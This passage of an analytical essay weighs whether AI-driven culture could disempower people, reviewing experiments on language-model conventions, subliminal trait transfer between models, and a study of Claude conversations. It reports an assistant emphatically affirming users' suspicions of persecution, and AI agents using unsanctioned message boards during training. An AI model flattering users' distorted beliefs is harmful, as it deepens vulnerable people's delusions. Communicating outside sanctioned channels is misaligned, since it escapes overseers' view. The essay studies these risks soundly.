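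Henrich thinks many useful customs spread because people copy those who succeed, so Davidson has a good precedent. But copying works less well when everyone holds a harmful belief or its damage is delayed because, as another reader of Kulveit's essay noted, people then cannot learn from their neighbours' suffering. Spending is also a poor guide to what people want for their society. The average TikTok user in the campus experiment would have paid to be rid of the platform but kept using it. Duvenaud makes a similar point about clickbait, which viewers regret watching and producers know is poor. Clickbait would still get more views if every viewer and producer had a loyal AI adviser.

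Kulveit's main objection is that Davidson ignores how far culture sets people's goals. He worries that AIs will produce ideas, such as the belief that AIs are humanity's rightful successors and deserve its resources, or that people should live in permanently pleasant simulations. People who believed these ideas would willingly spend their money on such goals. Kulveit does not think persuading them would take superhuman ability. He cites the philosopher William MacAskill, whose ideas led a substantial number of people to give away money or change careers for unselfish goals. The example supports his point, but many of those people would say they had heard good arguments, so a change of goals is not necessarily a loss.

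Kulveit predicts that people will probably feel fine as they lose control, because they will have learned from their culture to see the loss as moral progress. Sahoo calls such a loss "self-concealing" for the same reason. This is the problem of Elster's fox again, and it makes the prediction hard to test, since people could be content whether their culture served them well or had captured them. An observer would need another standard, such as people's health, or whether they kept their new values after learning how they had acquired them.

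Duvenaud agrees with Davidson that as long as people have money, some AI systems will profit by making culture that people enjoy. But he expects this niche to be tiny beside the culture that machines produce for one another, which could overwhelm it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Artists from these cultures have used modern tools to make and share more elaborate traditional work, but the cultures remain marginal in the states around them. The comparison gives Davidson some support, because a marginal culture can still be good to live in. It offers less reassurance about the security of such a culture, which depends heavily on how its powerful neighbours behave.

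Freedom from human limits would make machine culture indifferent to people rather than hostile, as readers of Kulveit's essay pointed out. One asked why ideas that spread among AI systems should favour AI power. The most successful ideas might be whichever ones AI systems tend to repeat, however strange. This is a good objection to any prediction that machine culture would turn against people. But indifference could still be harmful if machines and people competed for the same land or energy, as Duvenaud expects they eventually would.

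Another reader asked whether the argument proves too much, since social media platforms already spread ideas whether or not the believers are sane or powerful. The reader thought machine-spread ideas were likely to cause mild harm, and guessed that the probability of existential harm was about one in ten, assuming that people had AI advisers that did what their users intended.

If Hanson is right that cultures now rarely die out, competition between cultures had largely failed as a safeguard before AI arrived, so AI cannot be the main cause of that failure. A separate safeguard is that culture needs living people to carry it. Without AI, even a single world culture with no rival to replace it would still need people to hold its ideas.

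### What language models pass to one another

The novelty claim holds only if ideas can form and spread among AI systems without people choosing them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, used a naming game to test whether ideas can form this way. In each round, two randomly paired language models each chose a name from a list, and were rewarded if their choices matched and penalised if they did not. Populations settled on a single name without central direction. They could also develop a strong collective bias towards one name even when individual models had none.

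Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the models recognised the game and were reproducing conventions from their training data. The original researchers answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that a population following a script would not have responded to a minority of models that kept using a different name. Some populations of Llama models also switched from one shared name to another partway through, without such a minority.

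The reply makes a good case that the models adjusted to one another, though they may have learned how to do so from human examples. The experiment shows that AI systems can form a convention nobody chose for them, but not that they would form harmful ones, since the name had no effect outside the game.

Groups can also magnify a bias. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers nudged models from several companies towards one of two answers. When the nudge was strong enough and the models' answers were not too random, the group moved sharply into agreement. Near the point where this happened, a slightly stronger bias in each model could bring the whole group into agreement. But the researchers supplied part of the bias and set up the discussions, so the result does not show how often this happens when AI systems work together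 in practice.

Some traits pass between models through data that seems unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

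In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was fragile. In the openly available models they tested, it occurred when they trained a small add-on to the model, a method called LoRA that needs less computing, and disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions that preceded the question. One student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 13 per cent when given none, compared with 9 per cent before training. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues could not test their own explanation on those models because the company does not disclose how it fine-tunes them.

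A shared machine culture would need traits to pass between different kinds of model, and through number lists they hardly do.

| Study | Student built on the teacher's model | Student built on a different model |
|---|---|---|
| *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) | Acquired some of the traits tested | No transfer of three animal preferences, in either direction |
| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) | Named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of answers | Named cats in a few per cent of answers, up from none |
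| *Beyond Owls* (2026) | Became better at counting letters | Scored 9.5 per cent at counting letters, against 9.3 per cent for a comparison model |

*Beyond Owls* used ordinary written answers to unrelated requests instead of numbers, and its result suggests that skills do not pass easily between model families either. But *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites other research in which traits did pass between families through natural language, which is what AI systems mostly exchange. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that the usual experiments cannot show whether a student model has acquired its teacher's preference for cats or only the concept of a cat.

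In all these experiments, people chose the teacher, collected its output and trained the student. The results show that filtering data for visible content may not stop a trait from spreading, but they do not show that a trait could sustain itself through many generations of models. According to a 2026 post from Redwood Research, OpenAI has said that AI agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, but using such boards is not the same as forming a lasting culture.

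### What AI does to people's beliefs

The claim that AI intensifies an old misalignment is easier to test, because it concerns effects on people. Experiments on conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues suggest that AI can persuade people individually, toward a belief or away from it, at much lower cost than a human could. The experiments did not show that people passed their new beliefs on to others, but an idea doesn't need people to pass it on if AI already reaches everyone.

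For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied everyday use of AI by examining 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect users' privacy, the team had a language model rate each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. They also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user expressing regret.

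| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076 per cent, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted view | 0.048 per cent, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018 per cent, or about 1 in 5,600 |

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first would mean 76,000 severe cases daily. The potential for harm was concentrated in certain subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

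The assistant often caused the problem by agreeing emphatically with what users already suspected, for example that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. Users typically sought this agreement and built on it. The assistant seldom caused the problem by inventing falsehoods. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. A company that trained an assistant on such ratings could unintentionally make it more harmful, much as A/B tests can select for features that people would prefer not to have.

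Such conversations seem to have become more common in the rated set between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not rule out that this reflected a change in who submitted ratings. They mostly measured the potential for harm and could not see what users did after a conversation ended, so actual harm may be more common than the table suggests. They also had no comparison with what the same users would have heard from friends or online forums. The study gives some support to the claim that AI intensifies an old misalignment, because it found a known human weakness, a liking for agreement, in people's use of a product available at any hour. It offers little evidence that AI brings a new one, since the beliefs mostly came from the users.

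### Differences of degree and of kind

A change is one of degree if it makes an existing process faster, cheaper or more common, and one of kind if it removes something that every earlier culture depended on.

| | Culture before AI | Culture with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | People, with books and recordings as storage | People, and AI systems that can also revise an idea and argue for it | Kind |
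| Speed | From generations for a craft to hours for a rumour | AI can write and test a version for each person within seconds | Degree |
| Who selects | People, and feeds that rank posts by people's reactions | AI systems also choose what to write, recommend and learn from | Degree while human reactions guide them, kind if they mainly choose for one another |
| What stops a harmful idea | Evidence, rival ideas, deliberate reform and, in the end, a lack of living carriers | The same, except that AI can go on spreading an idea after its human carriers die; people can also retrain AI systems or switch them off | Degree while AI systems need people to run them, kind if they do not |

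The change in who selects which ideas spread may be the hardest to notice. A feed that ranks posts by clicks serves people badly in some ways, but it still depends on what they click. People's choices would gradually matter less as AI systems wrote more of what other AI systems read, summarised and trained on, and people might see little difference in their own feeds.
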